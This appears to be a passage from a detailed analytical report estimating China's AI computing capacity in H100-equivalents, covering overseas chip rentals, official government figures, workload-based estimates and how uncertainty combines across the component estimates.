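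The 9 million is not a likely value, and King doesn't treat it as one. It is about 50% more than the five leading American developers combined used at the end of 2025, which was about 6.1 million. At $4.55 an hour for a B300, renting that much would cost about $140 billion a year, nearly three times what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

King's lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. The true figure could be lower, because companies announce deals long before the chips are running and sometimes cancel them. The bound is close to ChinaTalk's median, but that is only weak support for either estimate, since both rely on press reports about many of the same projects.

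King adds that a million rented H100e would increase the compute available to China by at least 80%. ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e inside China, which would make the increase about 56%. King probably left out smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers, both of which ChinaTalk includes.

### Johor and Batam

The best evidence since then comes from Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam, which are both close to Singapore. Land and electricity are cheaper in Johor than in Singapore. In November 2026, ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data on individual sites to calculate that those in Johor and Batam with likely Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October.

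Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Two of them, Nusajaya and Kempas, belong to DayOne, and the third is Bridge's MY06. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam.

At Colossus 2's density, 700,000 H100e would need about 600 megawatts. That is a lot for a few sites to add in ten months, but DayOne's accounts make it believable. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than three times that of a year earlier, and 87% of it came from Malaysia.

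It is less certain that the tenants are Chinese than that the buildings exist. ChinaTalk calls the tenants "likely Chinese", and DayOne's customer figures support that, but they don't show how much of the equipment is AI chips. The concentration in Johor also partly reflects which sites Epoch AI tracks. Chinese companies also use chips elsewhere: Tencent's B200s are in Japan, and the White House has said that the Chinese developer Moonshot used Blackwell chips in Thailand.

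ChinaTalk now estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100e in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, which it defines as more than 2,000 chips. If 700,000 of that was added during 2026, they were renting only about 500,000 in such clusters at the end of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the April median of 1.03 million, unless that estimate included many clusters still under construction or rentals in smaller clusters add up to a lot.

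ChinaTalk estimated in April that rentals made up over a third of China's compute, and in November that they made up about a fifth. The amount of rented compute hardly changed, so the share fell mostly because the estimate for chips inside China rose. Rentals still make up a third of the compute usable for frontier training, because chips in China are more often in small clusters. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

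### The forecast for 2027

Before the United States restricted rentals in November 2026, the Institute for Progress forecast that the compute Chinese companies rent abroad would rise from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. It forecast that all the compute available to China would grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million over about the same period, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. Rentals would account for 43% of that increase, and their share of the total would rise from 22% to 32%.

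SemiAnalysis predicted slower growth, with overseas leasing by the large Chinese internet companies doubling by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts, according to ChinaTalk. That implies about 2 gigawatts today, enough for 2.3 million H100e at Colossus 2's density, or about twice what Chinese companies are renting according to the other estimates. Some of the leased power must be for ordinary servers or for halls that don't have chips yet. The Institute for Progress figure for the end of 2027 would need about 2.4 gigawatts at the same density, so Chinese companies may already have leased most of the necessary power, and getting chips into the buildings would be harder.

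Such a forecast can quickly go wrong. Oracle had reportedly agreed to lease Tencent 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia for five years, but it cancelled the deal in early November after US officials expressed concerns. If the chips were B300s, they would have provided about 250,000 H100e, or 14% of the forecast increase for 2027.

The November rule requires licences for all but small rentals, so the forecast of 2.8 million is now best read as an estimate of what Chinese companies would have rented without the rule. The Institute for Progress published the forecast while arguing for tighter limits on cloud access, but its starting figure of 1 million is close to ChinaTalk's.

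### How usable rented chips are

Latency, the delay in sending data over a distance, should not prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large-scale training. The chips in a training run exchange their results inside one data centre, and an engineer in Beijing only has to start the job, watch it and copy the finished model. Light in a fibre takes about 13 milliseconds to cover the 2,600 kilometres from Johor to Hong Kong, which would be a serious problem only if a company split one training run between the two places. ChinaTalk wrote in April that latency would probably prevent such training, but a reader correctly disagreed in the comments.

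Chinese companies do train abroad. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites people interviewed by the Financial Times, who said the two companies have run parts of the training of their latest models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. ChinaTalk mentions an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that six leading models from four Chinese developers used Blackwell chips. Those developers could only have rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

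The same reader thought China's limits on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Those limits shouldn't prevent a company from training on public web pages in Johor, but they make it harder to refine a model abroad on Chinese customers' conversations or to answer Chinese users' requests from there. Serving foreign users from abroad is easier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot held talks about renting clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs in Europe, mainly for inference.

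Chinese companies can rent large clusters abroad. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent rents in Japan have nearly five times the peak speed of the 25,000 older A100s that trained GPT-4. The cloud company that rents them out also maintains them, whereas Nvidia won't repair a smuggled cluster.

Chinese companies that rent chips abroad risk losing access to them. A company renting in Johor depends on its landlord, the landlord's suppliers and the US government. The new rule gives existing providers ninety days to get licences, which makes a five-year contract much less valuable. Tencent's president told investors in November that reduced access could slow development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

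Nvidia itself had already told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report that Tom's Hardware summarises in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and the limit reportedly applies only to new deals. The limit would make estimates harder, because analysts could no longer assume that a new site built for one Chinese tenant serves only that tenant.

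Asian cloud companies have started trying to resell their spare capacity to American buyers. The B300's rental price fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to the head of Liquid Compute, the start-up that compiles the price index. The rule may not explain the whole fall, since prices had been dropping throughout October, before it came out. If American customers take over the chips, China's share by access will fall even though the chips stay where they are.

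### One chip in two countries' shares

Counting rented chips by user instead of by owner lowers the American share by about five percentage points and raises the Chinese share by about the same amount. The table uses an example in which the world has 20 million H100e. American companies own 15.6 million, Chinese companies own 1.8 million, and companies from other countries own the rest. The example also assumes, for simplicity, that Chinese companies rent another 1 million, all from American owners.

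| How the rented chips count | United States | China | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the owner's country | 78% | 9% | 13% | 100% |
| For the user's country | 73% | 14% | 13% | 100% |
| For both | 78% | 14% | 13% | 105% |

The American lead over China is 8.7 to 1 if the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad count for their owners, 5.2 to 1 if they count for their users, and 5.6 to 1 if they count for both. The 5.2 figure assumes that American companies own all of these chips, but Japanese, Singaporean and Malaysian companies own some of them. Moving those chips to China's total reduces the shares of their owners' countries, not the American share.

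Shares based on customs records avoid this double counting but don't show which chips Chinese companies use abroad. A chip in Johor that a Chinese company rents counts for Malaysia, as part of the 18% of compute that Epoch AI assigns to countries other than the United States and China. Combining the 72% that this method gives the United States with ChinaTalk's 14% for China would count the Johor chip once, for China. It would still count a chip in Virginia twice if a Chinese company rented it.

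## Checking the total against official figures and against AI use

Several chip counts for China rely on the same evidence, so it is useful to check them against different evidence. The Chinese government publishes a national total for AI computing capacity, and ChinaTalk has estimated how much capacity China would need for the AI work it does.

### The government's figure

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announces the country's "intelligent computing" capacity about once a quarter. This is the capacity of AI chips, as opposed to ordinary servers and supercomputers, and is given in exaflops. An H100's 16-bit speed is 0.989 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), so one exaflop equals about 1,011 H100s.

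| End of | Exaflops | H100e | H100e added in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | 756,000 | |
| June 2025 | 788 | 797,000 | 40,000 |
| September 2025 | 1,054 (implied) | 1.07 million | 269,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 542,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 295,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 306,000 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 412,000 |

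The first figure comes from the website of the Digital China Summit (2025), a government conference. A vice-minister announced the second at another conference, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). China Daily (2026) and the World Internet Conference (2026) carried the next two announcements. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the latest ones in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) and *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026).

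The ministry labelled its March and June 2026 figures "FP16", meaning 16-bit numbers. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), a note from the consultancy Sinolytics, gives the same format for June 2025. Xinhua's report on September 2026 doesn't give a format, but the ministry compared that figure with the one a year earlier (up 146%), so it is presumably on the same scale. The September 2025 row is calculated from that growth rate. The same calculation for June 2025 gives 789 exaflops, and the ministry announced 788 at the time, so it doesn't seem to revise its old figures.

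The table uses 16-bit speeds instead of the usual 8-bit ones, which makes little difference for most of the chips China has.

Older official figures are on a different scale and look far smaller. A 2023 government plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, set a 2025 target of more than 300 exaflops of all kinds, with 35% of it intelligent computing. That is about 105 exaflops of intelligent computing, and the ministry reported fifteen times as much at the end of 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from the number format. The Digital China Summit's article describes the 748 exaflops of March 2025 as 35% of China's total computing power. Taken literally, this would put the total at about 2,100 exaflops, seven times the target. More likely, the 35% comes from the older scale, which used 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI finds that chips' 16-bit mode for AI work is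 on average about 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

### How officials arrive at it

The ministry's announcements don't specify which chips count, how fast they must be or whether they have to be running. The fullest published method dates from 2021, in the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the ministry's think tank. CAICT multiplied the number of AI chips shipped in each of the last six years by the average speed of a chip that year, then added up the results. It counted GPUs and other accelerators but left out personal computers, phones and small devices at the edge of networks. It also left out Hong Kong, where ByteDance and Tencent now have to keep many of their H200s.

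Like most chip counts, this method includes chips that aren't running. CAICT's results for 2020 were also hard to believe, with China holding 52% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States 19%. CAICT itself put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI server market at about 95%, so Nvidia would have had to send China about half of everything it made. Epoch AI assumes that China bought 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s. One likely cause is that sales data leave out chips that companies make and keep for themselves, such as Google's TPUs.

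The current series may rest on better data. 周 and 唐 report that the ministry has built an automatic system for monitoring computing capacity across the country, and the National Data Administration has one too. In December 2025 the Administration's system could monitor 857,000 petaflops, according to 高 (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. That was at most 54% of the 1.59 million petaflops that the agency gives for the end of the year, and less if the monitored part includes ordinary servers. By July 2026 a unified database covered 70% of the country's computing resources, according to the head of a state laboratory, speaking at a conference described in IThome's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). Officials must get the rest some other way, perhaps from shipments or from forms that operators fill in.

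Better coverage could make growth look faster than it is, because a chip that has been running for two years enters the total only when officials first register it. Something like this seems to have happened in 2025. In the second quarter the official total rose by only 40,000 H100e, although Huawei alone was making about 130,000 a quarter. In the fourth quarter it rose by 542,000, slightly more than Huawei made in the whole year. Chips don't arrive that unevenly, so the yearly level is more believable than any one quarter's increase.

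### Comparing it with the chip counts

At the end of 2025 the official total was equal to 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's count of the chips inside China is about 1.8 million, or about 1.4 million without the smuggled ones, so the official figure falls between the two. It isn't clear whether the official figure should include smuggled chips. Owning them is legal in China, but owners might worry that if they report them to the government, the news will reach Washington. The official figure is supposed to exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere, since it describes capacity in China.

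This is decent support for the chip count, and the best evidence against much higher estimates. If Chinese buyers had acquired several million H100e through channels that Western analysts can't see, officials who like to announce large numbers would have had to leave most of them out of the total. Inflation by officials is harder to rule out, because local governments want credit for their data centres, and a total built from their reports could count planned capacity as finished.

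The 2026 figures are a harder test. The official total grew by about 1 million H100e between January and September. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in the whole year, so at an even pace it would have made 660,000 by then. The remaining 350,000 or so would have to come from smaller Chinese designers, a few H200s, smuggled chips, and older chips that operators had only just installed or registered, which is possible but only just.

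The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur publish a series similar to the ministry's. They estimated China's intelligent computing capacity at 725.3 exaflops in 2024, as 谷 (2025) reported. Three months later the ministry's figure was 748 exaflops. The two figures are so close that they probably share data or a method, so they probably don't confirm each other independently.

IDC's forecasts have been less accurate. IDC (2025) expected 1,037 exaflops for 2025 and 2,782 for 2028. The ministry reported 1,590 for 2025, and its total has nearly reached the 2028 forecast. In a later edition, summarised by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, IDC and Inspur forecast 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026, up 87.9% from 2025. That implies about 1,371 for 2025, 14% less than the ministry's number. The ministry's total had passed the 2026 forecast by the end of September. The new forecast for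 2030 is 10,524 exaflops. A vice-president of a Chinese state research centre also expects nearly 10,000, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026). Reaching either figure would take growth of about 50% a year or less, far below the ministry's recent growth rate of 146%.

### The claim of 6,000 times

In April 2026, The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, compared the 1,882 exaflops with China's computing power on the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The article warned that the two figures weren't directly comparable. The business site Inc. Russia nevertheless argued that the gap was too large for differences in measurement to explain, and that it cast doubt on the effect of US export controls.

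This arithmetic puts China's listed machines at about 0.3 exaflops in total. To get on the list, an operator runs a benchmark that solves a huge set of equations using 64-bit numbers, and reports the speed the machine reached. The ministry's figure is in 16-bit operations and is almost certainly the chips' peak speed. An H200 does 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about 34 trillion at 64 bits, so its 16-bit speed is about 30 times its 64-bit speed. Machines also fall short of their peak on the benchmark. The current leader reaches about 80%, according to TOP500, which compiles the list. Together these two differences account for a factor of nearly 40 between the ministry's figure and the list's.

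The Star's article converts 1,882 exaflops to between 120 and 230 on the list's standard, which amounts to dividing by 16 or by 8. Those divisors are probably too small for AI chips. Dividing by 30 gives about 63 exaflops.

The remaining factor of about 160 arises because the list and the ministry cover different machines. Operators choose whether to submit to the TOP500, and companies that run AI data centres mostly don't. China also stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, after the United States had blacklisted some of the organisations that built them, according to Tom's Hardware. But the same comparison makes every country with AI data centres look as if it were hiding something. American companies owned about 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, worth some 15,400 exaflops at 16 bits. The entire November 2026 list adds up to 19.57 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's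 *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). By this comparison, American companies have nearly 800 times the power of all the listed supercomputers combined.

In June 2026 China entered a machine called LineShine in the TOP500, where it ranked first with 2.198 exaflops. The ministry's September figure is less than 1,200 times LineShine's speed alone, so this one submission cut the "dark" multiple by at least four-fifths in a few months, while China's AI capacity grew by more than a third. China has 18 systems on the list and the United States has 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

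LineShine also shows that the list has little to do with AI. It uses ordinary processors and no AI chips, and it runs just 3.6 times faster when it can use less precise numbers. Its speed is then about 7.9 exaflops, equal to the peak speed of 8,000 H100s. Huawei's Horinger campus has about ten times that capacity. *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (Global Times, 2026) notes that the ministry's figure uses a different measure from the list's, and the newspaper doesn't combine them even though it has good reason to promote China's computing capacity.

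### Idle data centres

The official total counts unused chips the same as busy ones. There is little hard evidence for the many stories of half-empty Chinese data centres, and people often misread the two official percentages that seem relevant.

The ministry reported that 71.4% of the racks in China's data centres had equipment in them in June 2026, counting ordinary servers as well as AI chips. This percentage should not be used to discount the official total of 2,185 exaflops. Empty racks hold no chips, so the total already excludes them, and racks with equipment may hold chips that nobody is using.

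The other comes from the National Data Administration's platform for sharing computing power between regions. According to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the platform could assign 110,000 petaflops to users, about 7% of the 1.59 million petaflops in the country at the end of 2025. The other 93% belongs mostly to owners who decide for themselves what to run, and it isn't idle.

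The best evidence on actual use is a remark by CAICT, the ministry's own think tank. Its industry and planning institute (2025) wrote that the load on AI data centres varies widely, especially at those led by local governments or state-backed companies. CAICT has little reason to exaggerate the problem, but it gave no percentage. According to Tao, more than 30 cities were building AI computing centres, and the central government encouraged them to build somewhat ahead of demand. CAICT thinks that training a leading model needs a cluster of 10,000 chips or more, while a centre with a few hundred petaflops (a few hundred H100e) is enough to adapt or run smaller models. The load varies because a city with a centre of that smaller size depends on local customers, who may not exist.

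*Full Stack* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, likewise calls the way Chinese policy allocates AI chips to companies inefficient and wasteful, but it also reports that ByteDance and Baidu complain of having too little compute. CAICT's cloud computing institute (2025) wrote that demand was outrunning supply, and its 2026 report on AI computing services listed the mismatch between supply and demand among the main constraints. Together, these sources suggest that chips sit idle in state-built centres while the companies that train the best models don't have enough. Nobody has published a national utilisation rate, so any figure for the idle share is a guess.

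That matters for the second check, because it depends almost entirely on such a rate.

### Working backwards from AI use

ChinaTalk published an estimate based on workloads the day after its chip count. It starts with the number of chips needed to answer all the requests made to AI systems in China if the chips ran around the clock, then adds chips for training and allows for unused chips.

| Step | Calculation | H100e |
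|---|---|---|
| Busy running models | Sum of estimates for each use | 237,000 |
| Installed for running models | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Installed for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Total in service | Sum of the previous two rows | about 558,000 |
| Total owned or rented | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The largest use in the 237,000 is businesses calling models through paid APIs, at 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk bases this estimate on OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than 1 trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At those minimums, they would use 290 trillion tokens a year, or 33 billion an hour. ChinaTalk assumes that an H100e handles 800,000 tokens an hour, so they would need about 41,000 H100e. It then adds other American companies, partly by intuition, and assumes that Chinese businesses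 use 40% as much as American ones.

Recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses videos for TikTok's Chinese sister app, add 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses add another 45,000, the figure the author is least confident in. China has 600–700 million cameras, and no one knows how much of their footage is analysed in data centres.

Some of ChinaTalk's smaller entries seem inconsistent. It assumes about 300 million casual users who each use roughly 1,000 tokens a day, and gives them a total of 1,000 H100e. At 800,000 tokens an hour per H100e, they would need about 15,600. ChinaTalk may have assumed much smaller models for casual use, but those models would have to be about fifteen times as efficient.

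The training estimate starts from the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised by half in case the company understated the figure. From there it builds up a national total of 298 million chip-hours, covering five large developers, ten medium ones, state and military projects, and work on images, video and self-driving cars. It assumes that each training chip is in use 80% of the time for four months a year, or 2,336 hours.

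The result then depends almost entirely on the last step. ChinaTalk divides by 20% because, at any moment, many of the chips China has bought are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Its range for that percentage is 10–30%.

| Assumption changed | Estimated total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 million |
| 10% of all chips in use | 5.6 million |
| 30% of all chips in use | 1.9 million |
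| Chips that run models busy 40% of the time | 3.6 million |
| Chips that run models busy 70% of the time | 2.3 million |
| Training chips in use all year | 2.4 million |

The last step also seems to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of all chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes idle chips, both those waiting for requests and those between training runs. The number working at an average moment is 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year), or 271,000. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published total. A total of 2.8 million would mean that only about 10% of China's chips are working at any moment, which is ChinaTalk's own pessimistic case.

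### Tokens and the agreement with the chip count

Chinese officials now publish a measure of AI use that could test ChinaTalk's figure of 237,000 H100e. The head of the National Data Administration said China used about 100 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025 and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). If each H100e processes 800,000 tokens an hour, 100 trillion tokens a day would keep 5.2 million H100e busy. That is 22 times ChinaTalk's figure and more than three times China's official capacity.

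Either the official token count is far too high or, more likely, the processing speed ChinaTalk assumed is far too low for it. Officials probably count the tokens that models read as well as those they write. Reading takes much less computing, particularly when a model has already stored most of a long conversation. Many of the tokens must also come from small models. But if an H100e can handle 20 or 30 times as many tokens as ChinaTalk assumed, ChinaTalk's figure for business use in China, the largest in its estimate, is too high unless Chinese businesses also use many more tokens than it assumed.

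The same official data show that use and capacity are only loosely connected. Daily tokens rose about a hundredfold during 2025, from just over 1 trillion, while official capacity roughly doubled. An estimate of China's chip stock that was right in January and then scaled up with token use would have been about 50 times too high by December. ChinaTalk's scenarios for the end of 2026 scale up capacity with use in this way. They give totals of 5, 11 or 22 million H100e if the work of running models grows by 2, 5 or 10 times, though the author doubts the last of these. By July 2026 daily tokens had reached "several hundred trillion", a government spokesperson said. The Institute for Progress nevertheless expected the compute available to China, including rented chips, to reach only 4.6 million H100e by the end of the year.

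ChinaTalk's two articles arrived at 2.7 and 2.8 million, and their authors didn't compare numbers until both had finished. That rules out copying, but the workload estimate is still only as precise as its inputs. Uncertainty in one percentage alone gives it a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million, so it would also have been consistent with a chip count twice as high or a third lower. The author acknowledges that both articles could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Without the double counting, the central estimate would have been half the chip count, and readers would probably have taken the gap as a sign of idle chips rather than as evidence against the count.

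The workload estimate makes extreme totals hard to believe. A stock of 300,000 H100e would have to run almost constantly to do the work ChinaTalk describes, and 10 million would be idle 97% of the time. No serious count of China's chips at the end of 2025 is near either number.

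## Adding up China's share and its uncertainty

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. This figure is the sum of four estimates, each with its own median and 90% interval.

| Part | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
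| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

China smuggled in about as much computing capacity as it bought legally. Three-quarters of the legal chips were H20s, which count for very little in H100e, so this conclusion is less strange than ChinaTalk says.

### How wide the range should be

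The published interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million comes from separately adding the low ends of the four estimates (1.75 million) and their high ends (4.82 million). That gives a 90% interval only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction by the same degree. If the errors were independent, the chance that all four true values lie below their low ends would be 0.05⁴, or about six in a million, and the interval would have roughly a 99% chance of containing the true total.

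For independent errors, there is a simple shortcut. Take the distance from each median to the end of its interval, square the distances, add them and take the square root. In thousands of H100e:

- Above the median: √(107² + 893² + 196² + 774²) ≈ 1,203, so the high end is 4.05 million.
- Below the median: √(68² + 259² + 344² + 426²) ≈ 609, so the low end is 2.24 million.

The same shortcut shows which part matters most. The next table sets each part's error to zero in turn.

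| Part known exactly | Interval for the total (million H100e) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24–4.05 | 1.81 |
| Legal purchases | 2.24–4.04 | 1.80 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 2.34–4.03 | 1.69 |
| Smuggled chips | 2.29–3.65 | 1.36 |
| Chips rented abroad | 2.41–3.77 | 1.36 |

Uncertainty about smuggling and uncertainty about rentals widen the range for China's share equally. Smuggling raises the high end more than rentals do, because the top of its interval is three times its median, while rentals lower the low end more. Perfect sales data from Nvidia would barely narrow the range.

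Rentals could be the bigger problem of the two, because their interval depends on a guess about how many deals nobody has found. King's upper bound of 9 million H100e is unlikely, but using it would bring the total to 10.8 million, more than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

The errors in the smuggling and rental estimates are probably not independent, because both estimates start from what journalists have uncovered and then allow for what they missed. If the press found half as much as ChinaTalk assumes, both figures double and the total is 4.3 million, above the high end of the independent range. But smuggling and renting are substitutes, so a year with a lot of smuggling is less likely to also have a lot of renting. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half, which led more Chinese companies to lease chips instead of using other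 routes such as smuggling.

Assuming a correlation of one half between all the errors gives an interval of 2.0 to 4.5 million. That correlation is also a guess, but it seems better than either extreme. ChinaTalk is more cautious in its text than in its interval, saying it is confident only that the total is right within an order of magnitude.

The medians don't strictly add up either. Smuggling and rentals have long tails on the high side, so the median of the sum is higher than the sum of the medians. Averaging two lopsided distributions raised Epoch AI's blended estimate of smuggling for the same reason. Fitting a lopsided curve to each part gives a median total of about 2.9 million instead of 2.84 million, a small correction compared with the others.

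### From 5% to 14%

Published figures for China's share at the end of 2025 range from 5% to 14%, mostly because they include different things. The table starts with the chips in Epoch AI's ownership data and adds the missing parts one at a time, using ChinaTalk's figures and a world total of 20 million H100e.

| Step | H100e added | Running total | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies got openly | 1,130,000 | 1,130,000 | 5.7% |
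| Smaller Chinese designers and older purchases | 237,000 | 1,367,000 | 6.8% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 1,819,000 | 9.1% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 2,845,000 | 14.2% |

Epoch AI describes the share at the first step as "just over 5%". The third step gives the share by location, and the last gives the share by access. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling produces nearly the same share without the second step, since 1.13 million plus 660,000 is 1.79 million, or 9%. Adding the second step raises the share to about 10%.

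The 10% that Epoch AI gets from customs and production data is also a share by location, so it can be compared with the 9%. Chinese import records probably capture some smuggled chips too. The 10% covers everything supplied from 2022 to the middle of 2026, when the world had about 32 million H100e, so it implies about 3.2 million in China. The chip count of 1.82 million is for six months earlier. Updating it to mid-2026 with the year's Chinese production and continued smuggling gives only about 2.5 million, or 8%. The customs figure may be somewhat too high, or the chip count too low. A difference of this size isn't surprising, because a customs estimate depends heavily on the assumed price per H100e.

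The 15% in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is close to the 14% only by coincidence. It is China's share, by location, of publicly known machines in March 2025. It leaves out the rented chips that make up over a third of the 14%, so the comparable figure is 9%. The world had roughly 10 million H100e that month, so 15% would have been 1.5 million, about twice the 756,000 that the Chinese government reported. Chinese officials have no obvious reason to report only half of what they have, so Chinese machines were probably overrepresented among the publicly known ones.

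### Other errors that adding creates

The same chip can be counted in two parts of the sum. The clearest example is the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites, which could be smuggled or rented. An analyst who added Epoch AI's smuggling figure to a separate count of rentals might count them twice. Together they equal about 111,000 H100e, or 4% of the total.

China's share will also be too high if its count includes chips that the world total leaves out. The world total of 20 million already includes the smuggled and rented chips as sales to other buyers, so moving them to China doesn't change it. Epoch AI's total does leave out the A100s that China bought before 2022 and most of the smaller Chinese designers in ChinaTalk's count, but adding them lowers China's share only from 14.2% to 14.1%. The omitted makers outside China matter more. If other designers had 10%, Epoch AI's upper limit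 for them, the world total would be about 22 million and China's share would be 12.8%.

Mismatched dates cause much larger errors because the world total grows so fast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that total in January 2026, and three months later ChinaTalk used 20 million. Dividing the same 2.8 million for China by the older total gives a share of 19% instead of 14%.

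Mixing units is a less obvious source of error. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP) that China can make 60,000 to 160,000 "Blackwell-equivalents" a year, or 227,400 to 606,400 "Hopper-equivalents". These figures count one Blackwell as 3.8 Hoppers, the ratio of a B300 to an H100 in total processing performance. In H100e the ratio is 2.5. Chinese chips have no fast 4-bit mode, so they count the same in either unit. Rented Blackwells count for 50% more in Hopper-equivalents, so a pool of 1 million H100e becomes 1.5 million Hopper-equivalents. Adding rentals in one unit to chips in the other therefore gives a meaningless total.

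CSIS, the think tank that published Harithas's paper, compares 4.6 million AI accelerators in China with 14.3 million in the United States in 2025. IFP's total for China in 2026 is also 4.6 million, but the two figures are not directly comparable because IFP's is in H100e and CSIS's is a count of chips. The CSIS figure still fits the other estimates quite well, since the 1.8 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025 were spread over about 4.8 million chips, according to ChinaTalk and CNAS.

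Some errors affect both China's total and the world's, so they partly cancel in China's share. If Epoch AI assumes too high a price for Nvidia's chips, for example, it counts too few H20s in China and too few H100s elsewhere. An error in rating Huawei's chips doesn't cancel this way because it mainly affects China's total. Rating the 910C at 0.6 of an H100, as DeepSeek's test suggested, instead of 0.77 lowers China's total by about 109,000 H100e and hardly changes the world's.

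### The total in late 2026

In October 2026, IFP put the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews. The figure covers the same four parts as ChinaTalk's sum, including about 1 million H100e of rentals, which leaves 3.6 million inside China. A month later, ChinaTalk published results from a new model, in which rentals were about a fifth of China's compute. It gave no total in its summary of the results, but the total follows from the size of the rented pool:

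1.2 million ÷ 20% = 6 million H100e

ChinaTalk's figure of 1.2 million covers rented clusters large enough for frontier training. ChinaTalk also says that 1.12 million H200s would roughly equal the whole rented pool, so nearly all rented capacity must be in such clusters. Using 1.12 million instead of 1.2 million gives a total of 5.6 million.

Rentals' share fell from 36% in April to a fifth because the estimate for chips inside China rose from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, while rentals grew by only about 17%. If that estimate hadn't changed, rentals' share would have risen to 40%.

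Chinese chipmakers did supply much of the increase. Tom's Hardware reports forecasts for 2026 of 1.6 million chips from Huawei, about 1 million from Alibaba and Baidu, and 300,000 from Cambricon, with a total of up to 3.5 million. About 1 million of those come from factories outside China. If each Huawei chip counts as 0.59 H100e, the average in Epoch AI's forecast, and each of the others as 0.17, the full 3.5 million come to about 1.3 million H100e, more than twice the top of the range IAPS quoted.

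The next table uses that output to bring the April count up to date.

| Step | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Inside China at the end of 2025 | 1.82 |
| Chips from Chinese designers, January to October 2026 | 1.05 |
| Smuggled chips, at ChinaTalk's rate for 2025 | 0.26 |
| Inside China at the end of October 2026 | 3.13 |
| Rented abroad | 1.2 |
| Total | 4.3 |

Without smuggled chips, the figure for inside China is about 2.4 million, close to the 2.6 million that the Chinese government reported for September. The total is slightly below IFP's 4.6 million and well below the 6 million that ChinaTalk's model implies.

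New chips therefore account for 1.3 million of the 3 million H100e that ChinaTalk's model adds inside China. The other 1.7 million must have another source, such as a higher estimate of the chips China already had or a different way of rating them. Part of it may be rounding, since the total is 5 million if "roughly a fifth" means 24%. ChinaTalk describes its numbers as illustrative, and the implied total is even less certain than the figures it comes from.

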